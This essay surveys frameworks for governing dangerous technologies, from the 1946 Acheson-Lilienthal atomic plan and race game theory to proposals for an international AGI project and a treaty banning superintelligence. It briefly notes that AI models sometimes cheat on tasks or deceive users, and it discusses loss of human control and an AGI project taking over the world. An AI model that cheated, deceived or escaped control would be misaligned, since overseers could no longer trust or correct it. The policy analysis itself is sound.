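# The ideal political framework for developing transformative dangerous technologies, compared with how governments work

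## What makes these technologies hard to govern, and what "ideal" means

A transformative dangerous technology is one that could change the economy or the balance of power worldwide, and whose misuse or failure could kill on a mass scale. Nuclear energy was the first, in 1945. Engineered pathogens became another as biologists learned to rewrite genomes. The current case is frontier AI, the most capable general AI systems at a given time. Each needs a framework of institutions, rules and powers to decide who may develop it, by what methods and under whose oversight. People who have studied the question disagree about which framework would be best and whether any real government could run it.

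States generally manage to govern aircraft, medicines and dams through licensing, even though all of these can kill when they fail. The three technologies are harder to govern because they combine several features: harm that crosses borders, irreversible failure, dual use (civilian and destructive uses of the same thing), a military advantage for whoever leads, and deep uncertainty about the size of the danger. They have these features in quite different degrees, which limits how far nuclear history can guide the governance of AI.

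### The features compared

Dangerous technologies can harm people far outside the country that develops them. On 28 April 1986 a radiation alarm at the Forsmark power station in Sweden gave the outside world its first sign of the accident at Chernobyl, about 1,100 kilometres away. Soviet officials had taken a risk that fell partly on Swedes. Fallout thins out with distance, but a contagious pathogen multiplies as it travels, and software can cross a border as fast as a network can carry it. A government that approved such a technology would not answer to the people it endangered abroad. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider the extreme case of superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. They point out that a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would share the risk of building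 it, and they conclude that fairness entitles her to a share of the gains.

Regulators usually learn from accidents. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and regulators change the rule. They can learn this way from a reactor accident, but a full nuclear exchange might leave no chance to apply the lesson. A release can also be hard to reverse. An influenza strain that reappeared in 1977 was so close to samples from around 1950 that many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, and it circulated for some thirty years afterwards. Once an AI developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can keep a copy, and no later order can recover them all. Bostrom and colleagues also worry that advanced AI could help someone discover a weapon that is cheap and easy to make once invented. Bostrom generalised this worry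 as the vulnerable world hypothesis.

Of the three technologies, nuclear energy has the dual-use problem that is easiest to manage. Reactor fuel is uranium enriched to 3 to 5% of the fissile isotope, while a weapon needs about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both, but they fill large buildings and run on a scarce material that inspectors can weigh. Biology has no such bottleneck, because much of the equipment for making a vaccine can also make a virus more dangerous, and it fits in an ordinary laboratory. Frontier AI falls between the two. Training the largest systems takes a great deal of compute, the computing power supplied by specialised chips, which is hard to hide. Running a finished system takes far less, and a system that finds software flaws for a defender will also find them for an attacker.

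These technologies rank differently by military stakes. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb for four years, and every other great power felt that it had to follow. Germ weapons are slow, unreliable and liable to infect the side that uses them, which is largely why the United States could renounce them in 1969 without much difficulty. The military stakes of AI might be similar to those of the bomb, or much higher. In some scenarios, Bostrom and colleagues write, whoever first controls a superintelligent system gains an advantage that lets it determine the whole future. They present this as a possibility, not a forecast, but finding it plausible is enough for a government to start acting on it.

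These technologies are also hard to govern because their effects are uncertain. Physicists could calculate much, but not all, of what a nuclear bomb would do. The American Castle Bravo test of 1954 released about two and a half times the energy its designers had predicted. Nobody can ethically test how a new pathogen spreads among people. With AI, people disagree even about whether a catastrophe is likely. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, sorts the unknowns into technical ones (how fast the systems improve, how hard they are to make safe), unknowns of deployment (who builds them, and with what resources) and unknowns of governance (which interventions could work, and when). Two honest governments can read the same evidence, make different assumptions about these unknowns and adopt opposite policies.

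### Why developers race

In a race dynamic, each developer cuts back on safety because it fears that a rival will build the technology first. This can happen even when no developer is reckless or confused.

Two developers compete for a prize of 100, which goes to the winner unless a disaster leaves both with nothing. If both are careful, they are equally likely to win and there is no risk of disaster, so each expects 50. If only one hurries, the risk of disaster is 20%, and when there is no disaster the hasty developer wins 90% of the time. The hasty developer then expects 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72 and the careful one 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 = 8. If both hurry, they are again equally likely to win, but the risk of disaster is 40%, so each expects 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30.

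| A developer's expected gain | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| If it is careful | 50 | 8 |
| If it is hasty | 72 | 30 |

Each side does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. If the rival doesn't hurry, hurrying yields 72 instead of 50, and if the rival does, it yields 30 instead of 8. So both hurry and get 30 each, when they could have had 50 each if neither had hurried. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

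So far, a developer loses only the prize in a disaster. Now suppose each developer also loses an amount D whenever disaster strikes. Against a careful rival, caution still yields 50, while haste yields 72 − 0.2D. Against a hasty rival, caution yields 8 − 0.2D and haste yields 30 − 0.4D. In both cases, haste adds 22 to the expected prize and 20 percentage points to the risk, so caution becomes the better choice once D exceeds 22 / 0.2 = 110, which is more than the prize itself. If a disaster were exactly as bad as winning is good (D = 100), both developers would still hurry, and each would expect to lose 10.

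The threshold of 110 also depends on several assumptions. It covers only the harm that the developer bears or cares about, so a company that counts only a tenth of the harm it does will hurry until the full harm passes 1,100. If each developer thinks that its own haste adds only 5 points of risk, the threshold rises from 110 to 710. Hostility also raises it, from 110 to 215 if each side counts a rival's victory as a loss of 50.

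Trust starts to matter if two hasty developers face a 36% risk instead of 40%, as they would if each independently added a 20% risk. Caution is then the better choice against a careful rival once D passes 110, but against a hasty rival only once D passes 150. Between those values, each side wants to be careful if and only if the other is. An agreement that both sides could check would be enough to end the race in that range, whereas below 110 each would have a reason to cheat.

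Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a fuller model, which they say applies to other technology races as well as to AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, disaster 0, and a rival's success 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, lowering safety by a small amount δ raises a team's chance of winning by δ/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it also raises the risk of disaster by δ in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*),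 or zero once μ reaches *en*.

With μ set at 1, so that capability varies over as wide a range as safety does, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
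| Five teams, half enmity | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Having fewer teams usually does too, but when capability matters a lot and teams know only their own, extra teams can lower the risk. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. These results are not evidence of how real laboratories behave. The model assumes that teams are identical, that they choose only once, and that they lose nothing in a disaster except the success they would have had. It therefore leaves out the further cost D that could restrain the two developers above. Together, the two models show which conditions a framework would have to change: the number of racers, what they know, how much they mind losing, and how much a disaster would harm them.

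### Tests for a framework

People with different politics will want different things from a framework besides ending the race. Bostrom and colleagues try to list what it should achieve without choosing between ideologies, using what they call a "vector field" approach. They start with the weight X that a person already thinks a state should give to, say, economic equality, and ask how the special circumstances Y of superintelligence should change it. They write the result as *f*<sub>Y</sub>(X). If each political position is a point on a map, the change is an arrow from that point, and they hope that many of the arrows point the same way.

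Their example of a basic income shows how this can work. If world output grew 50- to 75-fold, about six doublings, 5% of it would pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. A socialist and a libertarian start from different views of such payments, but both should favour them more in that world than in this one, because the same payments would take a much smaller share of output. If every ideology needed its own separate answer, they concede, *f* would be just a lookup table and the method would be useless.

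They arrange the results under four headings, and each aim can serve as a test.

Efficiency covers reaching the benefits without needless delay, making the technology safe at a bearable cost, and avoiding chaos along the way. It also covers "conditional stabilization", which means being able to take drastic measures in time if rivals would otherwise fail to coordinate, with catastrophic results.

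An ideal framework should give everyone exposed to the risk a share of the benefits. It should also fulfill wishes that hardly anyone opposes and that cost a minute fraction of total wealth, and avoid needlessly concentrating or reshuffling wealth and power.

Only AI raises the issue of population, because it could create digital minds. If those minds can suffer, a framework should prevent their mistreatment, and if they can vote, it has to account for their ability to copy themselves before an election.

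Process concerns the people who make decisions. They need to be wise and to understand the technology well. They must either act fast or be able to slow events down enough to keep up, and they must be able to adapt old rules and norms to new circumstances.

The population tests don't apply to nuclear energy and pathogens, but the rest carry over fairly well. However, these tests can conflict. Stabilisation might require worldwide surveillance or a single supreme decision-making body, and the allocation tests count that concentration of power against a framework. The method gives directions but no magnitudes, so it can't determine which test should give way. The list should also include two issues that keep recurring in the dispute over frameworks: whether rival states would accept an arrangement and keep to it, and accountability. The paper discusses accountability alongside consent and participation,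 but as a norm that AI may undermine rather than as a test.

### Ideals and real governments

A framework that looks good on paper can fail in use, so the assumptions behind the word "ideal" matter. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls looked for the principles that would suit a society whose members all comply with them. Wiens (2015), in *Assessing Ideal Theories*, lists further simplifying assumptions that Rawls makes: citizens have a sense of justice that keeps them from exploiting one another, there are enough resources to protect everyone's basic liberties, and the society has no dealings across its borders. These assumptions remove most of the problem of governing dangerous technologies, because nobody races under full compliance and a closed society has no rivals. Here, an "ideal" framework therefore means what non-ideal theory looks for, which is the best option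 when some people and states will not comply and institutions are flawed.

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting as many of the others as possible is not in general the best remaining option. Designing for a perfect world and then getting as close to it as possible is therefore not always the right approach. *Affirmative Action and the General Theory of the Second Best* (Blog of the APA, 2023) describes this approach as a habit among philosophers. They reason, for example, that because race would have no bearing on university admissions in a perfectly just society, policies that remove it from admissions in existing society must be right. *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) illustrates the problem with a cook who has forgotten to buy chocolate. The cook should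 make something else or go to a bakery rather than follow the rest of a chocolate cake recipe.

In an example from Wiens, apples sell for $3 a pound and bananas for $1, each at what it costs to produce one more pound, while a monopolist sells coconuts for $3 that cost $1.50 to produce. Buyers therefore treat a coconut and a pound of apples as equal in value, although the economy could produce two coconuts for the cost of that pound. The theorem shows that if nobody can break the monopoly, keeping apples and bananas priced at cost may not be best, or even better than leaving all the prices wrong. Lancaster's illustration, which Gradoz reproduces, has three industries: one competitive, one a monopoly that can't be regulated, and one a regulated monopoly. The regulator should generally set the regulated monopoly's price above cost.

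The race model has its own second-best problem. Ideally, developers would trust each other and be open about their progress. But if they don't trust each other and nobody can change that, openness alone raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% in the first row of the table.

Scholars disagree about how much the theorem proves about politics. Wiens thinks most philosophers have misread it. On his reading, it applies when one of the ideal's own principles will stay unsatisfied, not merely when the world is less tidy than a theorist assumed. In that case he takes it as a warning that steady steps towards the ideal need not be improvements, and in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (2020) he extended the result to the choice of principles themselves. *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* fairly objects that the result concerns ratios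 between quantities that trade off against each other, and shows little about whether to approach an ideal in general. This section needs only the modest reading in Lipsey's *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012), that the effect of any one policy change on welfare varies with its context. So half of an international authority, or a licensing law without inspectors, should be judged by its own effects rather than by its resemblance to something better.

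In *Information and Efficiency*, Demsetz (1969) accused his fellow economist Kenneth Arrow of taking a "nirvana approach", according to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*. This approach compares an existing arrangement with an ideal and declares the existing one inefficient if it falls short. Demsetz held that the real choice is between institutions that could actually exist. He named three fallacies that the nirvana approach invites, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021): supposing that some other arrangement must be better, that an improvement can come without any sacrifice, and that people might behave differently from the way they do. All three appear in arguments about AI. Someone who compares a real regulator, short of staff and under pressure from industry, with an imagined world body of disinterested experts commits at least the first and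 the third. The present arrangement must also be compared with alternatives that could exist, so Demsetz's objection does not favour the status quo.

Ingham and Wiens (2025) add rules for making such comparisons fair. A comparison is obscure if an alternative is too vague to assess, mismatched if the background conditions differ between alternatives, and irrelevant if those conditions are the wrong ones for the purpose. Mismatched comparisons are common in this field. An advocate of a treaty imagines a cooperative China, while an advocate of a national project imagines a hostile one, so each concludes that their own proposal is better.

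Critics of describing ideal institutions for AI say that such visions disregard differences between people, excuse present harm for the sake of a distant goal, and give no help while the technology's path is so uncertain. Defenders reply that a design for institutions need not dictate how anyone lives, that people can revise the goal as they learn, and that making a plan shows its makers what they want even if they never carry it out. The replies to the first two objections seem sound. On the third, Demsetz himself conceded that an ideal can serve as a standard, so long as one measures every practical alternative against it. Wiens now allows less, holding that idealised models clarify concepts but do not show what to aim for. In a forthcoming paper, he, Hankins and Muldoon describe a practical trade-off in which pursuing an ideal may require short-term sacrifices, while steady small improvements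 can make the ideal harder to reach. For instance, a licensing system that made a few AI companies safer and richer might also give them the means to block an international authority later.

### Five views

*Advanced AI Governance* observes that much of the disagreement about what to do comes from different estimates of the technical, deployment and governance unknowns. People who share an ideal can still want different frameworks, and most proposals reflect one of five views. The first is to give the dangerous work to an international authority that owns it, an idea that goes back to the failed negotiations of 1946 over atomic energy. The second is to ban or slow the work everywhere until its developers can show that it is safe. The third is a national project, in which a single state runs development itself, perhaps with allies. Its supporters expect somebody to win the race and would rather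 it were a government they trust. The fourth, which is more familiar, is to leave the work to private companies but require them to obtain a licence first and submit to outside audits. The fifth is to keep development spread among many developers and invest heavily in defences, because its supporters fear a monopoly on the technology at least as much as its misuse.

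## An international authority that owns the dangerous work

The case for common ownership starts with removing the incentive to race. If the two developers in the earlier example gave the work to a single body and split what it produced, each could expect 50, the same as if both had competed carefully, and neither would have a rival to outrun. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies three dangers in a race to superintelligence: a rival wins, the race sets off a war, or humans lose control of the systems they are hurrying to build. A body that all the powers shared would reduce each of these risks, as long as nobody was secretly working outside it.

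Common ownership should also make cheating easier to catch. Under a treaty that only bans bombs, an inspector who finds a uranium mine has to work out what its owner means to do with the ore. If an international body owns every lawful mine, the inspector only has to find a mine that the body doesn't own. Supporters are therefore relying on more than goodwill, since they expect states to have less reason to cheat and cheating to be easier to prove.

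The most detailed version of the argument is a 1946 plan usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. In January of that year the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study the control of atomic energy, and the committee asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the consultants. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, and three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. They wrote the report in under eight weeks.

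### Why inspection alone would fail

Barnard, Oppenheimer and their fellow consultants (1946) first tried to design a good inspection system, but unanimously gave up on it. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* argues that because atomic energy is dual use, a treaty that allowed power stations and banned bombs would depend on each state's word. A secret atomic arsenal could be so devastating in a surprise attack that a state would have a strong reason to start building one if it merely suspected a neighbour of doing so.

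Inspectors would also have to know as much as the people they were inspecting, because nobody can look intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. But scientists that good would not want to spend their careers auditing other people's plants. By one estimate, guarding a single diffusion plant (which enriches uranium) against theft of its product would take 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Barnard and colleagues expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

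They called inspection a vital part of any system, but they wanted to give inspectors less to look for. They thought this was possible because atomic energy depends on uranium, the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also yield explosive material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. Both occur in high concentrations only in special geological conditions. They wrote that protection would be vastly more difficult if clay or iron could yield atomic energy.

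### What the Atomic Development Authority would own

The plan would create an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. Barnard and colleagues called an activity dangerous if it helped solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning it into a weapon. The Authority would have a monopoly on these activities. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits, run the mines and refineries, and operate every enrichment plant and every reactor that made plutonium. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, on the grounds that the body responsible for preventing atomic war has to be the first to learn of a new way to make a bomb. This work was also supposed to attract able scientists, which a police force could not do.

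States and companies could still use radioactive tracers in medicine and research under licence, run small research reactors and, after some years, build power stations of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts. The Authority would approve the designs and lease out the fuel instead of selling it, so that the lease gave its staff a right to visit. Making that fuel would generate about as much power as the licensed stations did, so the Authority would produce about half of the world's atomic power. If it suspected secret work in a place it had no right to enter, it could present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the state to let the Authority in.

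The power stations were a weak point. They would run on "denatured" fuel, which contains an added isotope meant to make it unsuitable for bombs. Barnard and colleagues overstated this protection. They wrote that no known method could make an effective explosive from the fuel without first removing the isotope, and that a state which diverted the fuel from one power station might need two or three years to make a few weapons. Twelve days after publishing the report, the government issued a correction in a State Department press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The twelve scientists who signed it included Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, two of the five consultants. They explained that in some cases denatured material could still make a bomb, though a much less effective one. Building plants to remove the isotope and processing enough material would take one to three years, but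 a state that already had such plants could be producing bombs within months.

The mistake made the licensed sector look safer than it was, but it did not affect the case for the Authority owning mines and enrichment plants. Barnard and colleagues had also warned that the line between safe and dangerous work would move. Reclassifying power stations as dangerous would have given the Authority a monopoly on nearly all atomic power, making it larger and more intrusive than the body they described.

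### Insurance against collapse, and the American handover

The Authority could not have defended its plants against the host country's army, and Barnard and colleagues thought a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. They proposed to spread the plants and stockpiles among countries so that no state could gain much by seizing those on its own soil, since the others would have similar facilities on theirs. According to *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, a state would need a year or more after a seizure to produce enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war. The host country could choose the site and would get the electricity, but which countries got a plant would depend on strategic balance.

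This insurance protects against a surprise but not a new race. If the Authority collapsed, several powers would each have a plant ready to convert and a good reason to convert it. Some would not have had one without the plan. Barnard and colleagues accepted this because they expected the American monopoly to end within roughly five to twenty years anyway.

The United States would hand over its knowledge and its facilities in stages:

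| Stage | What the United States would disclose |
|---|---|
| Talks at the United Nations | Enough theory for other states to judge the plan |
| States set up the Authority | Most of the remaining scientific knowledge |
| The Authority prepares to run production plants | Industrial methods |
| The Authority prepares to study explosives | How to build the bomb |

The authority would take control of physical things in a similar order, starting with raw materials, then production plants and finally explosives. Acheson's committee estimated that the first-stage disclosures might shorten a well-equipped state's five-year programme by one year, and it doubted that any state apart from Britain and Canada could manage such a programme at all. The plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. If the plan broke down halfway, the Americans would still have facilities at home and be in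 what Barnard and colleagues called a "favorable position".

That helps explain why hard-headed officials supported such a radical plan. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, signed the letter recommending it as a framework. But under the same schedule, other states were to open their territory to the Authority's geologists while the United States went on making bombs until an unspecified later date. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, altered the plan before presenting it in June 1946, and the negotiations had failed by the end of the year.

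### Shared projects for AI

The 1946 design depended on uranium as a bottleneck, so an AI version needs its own, and compute is the obvious candidate. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the supply of advanced chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the international nuclear control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He expected the largest training runs to need investments of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, which almost no company could afford. He therefore proposes that the United States and its allies form a public-private partnership to train frontier AI. It would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining projects and eventually reach agreements with adversaries.

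Chips are a less dependable bottleneck than uranium. A bomb will always need a certain amount of fissile material, but better algorithms can get the same performance out of fewer chips. Belfield accepts that his scenarios would be much less compelling if algorithms improved a lot or developers learned to spread training across many sites. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the 1946 negotiations, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) also note that private companies develop most AI, knowledge of it is widespread, and it is already used throughout the economy. In 1946, by contrast, the American government owned nearly everything it was offering to hand over.

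CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954, is a common model for a joint AI project. Its members jointly pay for machines that few of them would build alone, and each has one vote on its council. Its convention requires it to make its results public and to stay out of military work. A similar AI laboratory could do useful safety research, but if it also built the most capable systems and published everything, it would spread the technology it was meant to contain. CERN's members are also free to build their own accelerators, so CERN offers no precedent for the ban on rival projects that an AI version would need to end a race.

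Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests a different precedent in Intelsat, a commercial venture owned by many governments. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought, a research organisation, expects its main uses to be commercial, which makes a scientific laboratory or a weapons project a poor guide. Intelsat built and owned the first global network of communications satellites. It began in 1964 under interim terms that gave the United States a majority, and its members later negotiated permanent terms.

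Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this precedent into a draft treaty, while warning that the specifics are almost certainly wrong. There would be nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to making chips. Taiwan is also essential, but the draft leaves it out of the founding group so that China might agree to join later. Members would fund the project, and in most cases their votes would match their shares:

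| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Later members and companies, which buy in by stages (companies get no vote) | 23% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |

The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, a drawback that Forethought accepts in exchange for a lead big enough to let the project slow down at dangerous moments. Nobody in a member country could train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> calculations without the project's approval. Like the ban on private mining in 1946, this limit would make unapproved work a violation whatever the developer's purpose. A data centre is easier to disguise than a mine, though, because lawful and unlawful ones look much the same from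 outside.

Countries that stayed out but kept to the limit would be "in good standing". They would receive cheap access to some of the models, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and the reserved 10% of the equity. Half of that equity would be split equally among countries and half according to population. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

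A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, which values to train into it or how to enforce the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), so any four founders could block one. The other members could therefore stop the United States from deploying a model, but they could not vote to punish it for breaking the treaty, because they would have at most 48% of the votes between them. If companies bought the whole 23% and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 68%, and only the need for the founders' consent would keep it from making major decisions alone.

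The real checks on American power would be physical. Half of the computing capacity would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that using them would require six founders to agree. These measures resemble the scattered plants of 1946. Forethought thinks the United States would accept them to share costs, gain foreign talent and secure its supply of chips, and perhaps because the chip-making countries could threaten to withhold essential equipment.

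### If the project became a world government

Ownership would matter even more if the first AGI project came to rule the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that this is a serious possibility. If developers learn to make AI reliably follow its instructions, somebody has to write those instructions and decide what happens when they are unclear. By default, that will be the project's governing board. If AGI also speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence soon follows, the project could automate most of the economy, build an army, disarm other states and prevent anyone else from catching up. The project alone would then decide whether to give power back.

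Each step could fail, because progress might be slow, rivals might be close behind, or the AI might not follow instructions. Forethought presents the outcome as one possibility among several, and says it depends on how fast, prolonged and concentrated the acceleration is. It also considers a private company the least likely to end up in this position, because the company's government could step in.

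Forethought draws several tentative conclusions from this possibility. Governments should run the project, because company boards were never meant to hold political power. Several governments should share it, so that if one turned authoritarian the others could resist. The votes should be fixed in advance, since a country could otherwise gain power by creating digital citizens. The first arrangement should be temporary, because people will design a better one after more thought and with AGI's help. The draft treaty calls for a permanent settlement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

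Forethought's most debatable conclusion is that a coalition of democracies would be nearly as good as a body representing everyone. It argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. This treats every tenfold increase as equally valuable, which is strange because the last one covers most of humanity. By the fairness test of Bostrom and colleagues, those people have a claim because they share the risk. Forethought's stronger argument is the practical one that the United States would probably refuse a global democracy and go ahead alone.

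A shared project is less likely to become one leader's dictatorship, but the rest of the world would find it harder to stop. Forethought notes that a group of governments would have more military power than any one of them, could contain the whole chip supply chain and would face fewer potential adversaries.

### Objections and replies

Forethought concedes that an international project would be more bureaucratic than an American one and could fall behind its competitors or make dangerous mistakes. It argues that the American majority would keep ordinary business moving and that the project's lead would leave time for other decisions. Slowness is also partly desirable when deciding whether to release a powerful system. These arguments are weaker when the project needs to change course quickly. If a deployed model turned out to have a flaw in its basic values, changing those values would require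 the same two-thirds majorities as deploying it did. It would be safer to let a few founders stop the work and require many to restart it. The kill switches could make this possible if each founder could use them alone.

A shared project would also give more people a chance to steal its secrets. One reader who commented on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that keeping the technology from spreading would be hard, if not impossible, and that this could be enough to rule the idea out. The problem is worse than it was in 1946, because a spy who copied the plans for a bomb still needed an industry to build it, whereas someone who copies a model's weights needs only enough chips to run them. Splitting the encrypted weights would help, but researchers would still know the ideas behind them. But in 2024, Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached the third of five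 security levels defined by the research institute RAND, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. An international project with a few heavily guarded sites might well do better, even with more nationalities on its staff.

Deadlock is a harder problem to solve. When states discussed atomic control in 1946, Mexico proposed a clause stating that the great powers' veto in the Security Council "shall have no relation to the work of the authority," but the working committee could not agree on it (United Nations, 1946). Forethought avoids this problem by giving the United States a majority and leaving its main rival out of the founding group. It admits that its project would be less legitimate than a United Nations one and less likely to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict. Rendall and colleagues believe that China does not yet seem bent on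 racing to superintelligence, but an ultimatum to stop frontier training or lose all AI trade might change that. A body that includes every power may be unable to act, but leaving out a major power, as Forethought proposes, does not end the race and so gives up much of what made common ownership attractive.

Finally, members might have no way out if the authority proved incompetent or someone inside it seized control. A State Department paper on a proposed United Nations pool of nuclear material noted that states contributing only small amounts could fall back on their own stockpiles, but the safety of states that handed over everything would depend on how well the pool was guarded. The 1946 plan addressed this danger by leaving a plant within reach of each major power. That might have been enough for nuclear weapons because, as Zaidi and Dafoe observe, more of them add little strategic value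 once a state can be sure of striking back. They see no similar limit for AI. A founding member that switched off the data centres on its soil might still be far behind whoever had kept a working copy of the model.

The same problem affects Forethought's temporary terms. If the project had already become a world government, no outside power could make it step down when those terms expired. Waiting until after AGI to settle the permanent terms might produce wiser ones, but the founders would have to agree before AGI on who could shut the project down, while they still had power over it.

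## A ban or slowdown until safety is shown

An international project would still build the dangerous technology, and its members would have to stop in time if something went wrong. Supporters of a ban think governments should forbid anyone from building a technology that might kill everyone until its developers show that it won't. Others, including the heads of some leading AI companies, want to slow development but not stop it.

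### The burden of proof

Drug companies already have to show that a medicine is safe before they can sell it. Supporters of a ban want AI developers to meet a similar burden earlier, before they build the most capable systems. A regulator can withdraw a harmful drug, but nobody could withdraw a superintelligence that had escaped human control. The danger might also arise during training, before there is a product to examine. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that nobody can confidently predict a new system's abilities before training it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival.

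Supporters of a ban or slowdown also doubt that any developer could show today that its system is safe. An AI system's behaviour comes from an automated process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, rather than from code that engineers write line by line, and the result is largely opaque even to the people who ran the process. Users can still trick models into answering requests they should refuse, and models sometimes cheat on tasks or deceive users despite their developers' efforts. These failures are well documented, but the further claim that people who cannot solve them will not control a superintelligence cannot yet be tested, because no such system exists.

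Scher and colleagues rely heavily on a 10% chance of human extinction, a figure they attribute to many experts. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. These figures are opinions rather than measurements, but the argument only requires that nobody can show the risk is tiny. Governments already demand strict precautions in the nuclear industry against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

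The shortest statement of this position is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in late 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep the result under control, and until the public strongly supports it. Even if scientists agreed that development was safe, the prohibition would remain until the public also supported it. The institute objects that companies are pursuing the technology without broad public consent. This resembles the fairness argument of Bostrom and colleagues that everyone who shares the risk has a claim.

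One undated copy of the statement lists 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from another group's petition. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, the signatories include five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right. The AI blogger thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that, in the organisers' own polling, 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. This is evidence that the idea is popular, but it is weak evidence that people would accept the chip inspections and research bans a prohibition might require, because the statement doesn't mention them.

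Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argued for a treaty in Persuasion in June 2026. He argues that even solving the control problem would not be enough, since another company or country could still rush ahead without the solution. He believes governments could enforce a ban while advanced AI depends on chips made almost entirely by one Taiwanese company, TSMC, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. He warns that better algorithms and smaller chips could end that opportunity within a few years. He therefore wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and lead an agreement whose members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tried to build it.

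Miotti has good evidence for the bottleneck, but less evidence that such a treaty would work. He notes that sceptics also doubted nuclear non-proliferation, yet no nuclear weapon has gone off in a conflict since 1945. Fear of retaliation might explain that just as well, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons. In September, Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

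### What the draft agreement would forbid

Scher and colleagues wrote a full draft treaty of fifteen articles in November 2025. In a 2026 conference version, they present it as one way to carry out the prohibition that the public statement demands. Members would promise not to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test a system for that ability, the draft limits things that inspectors can count, such as chips and the number of calculations in a training run. It makes the burden of proof a legal rule by requiring members to treat any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says it is for.

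| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
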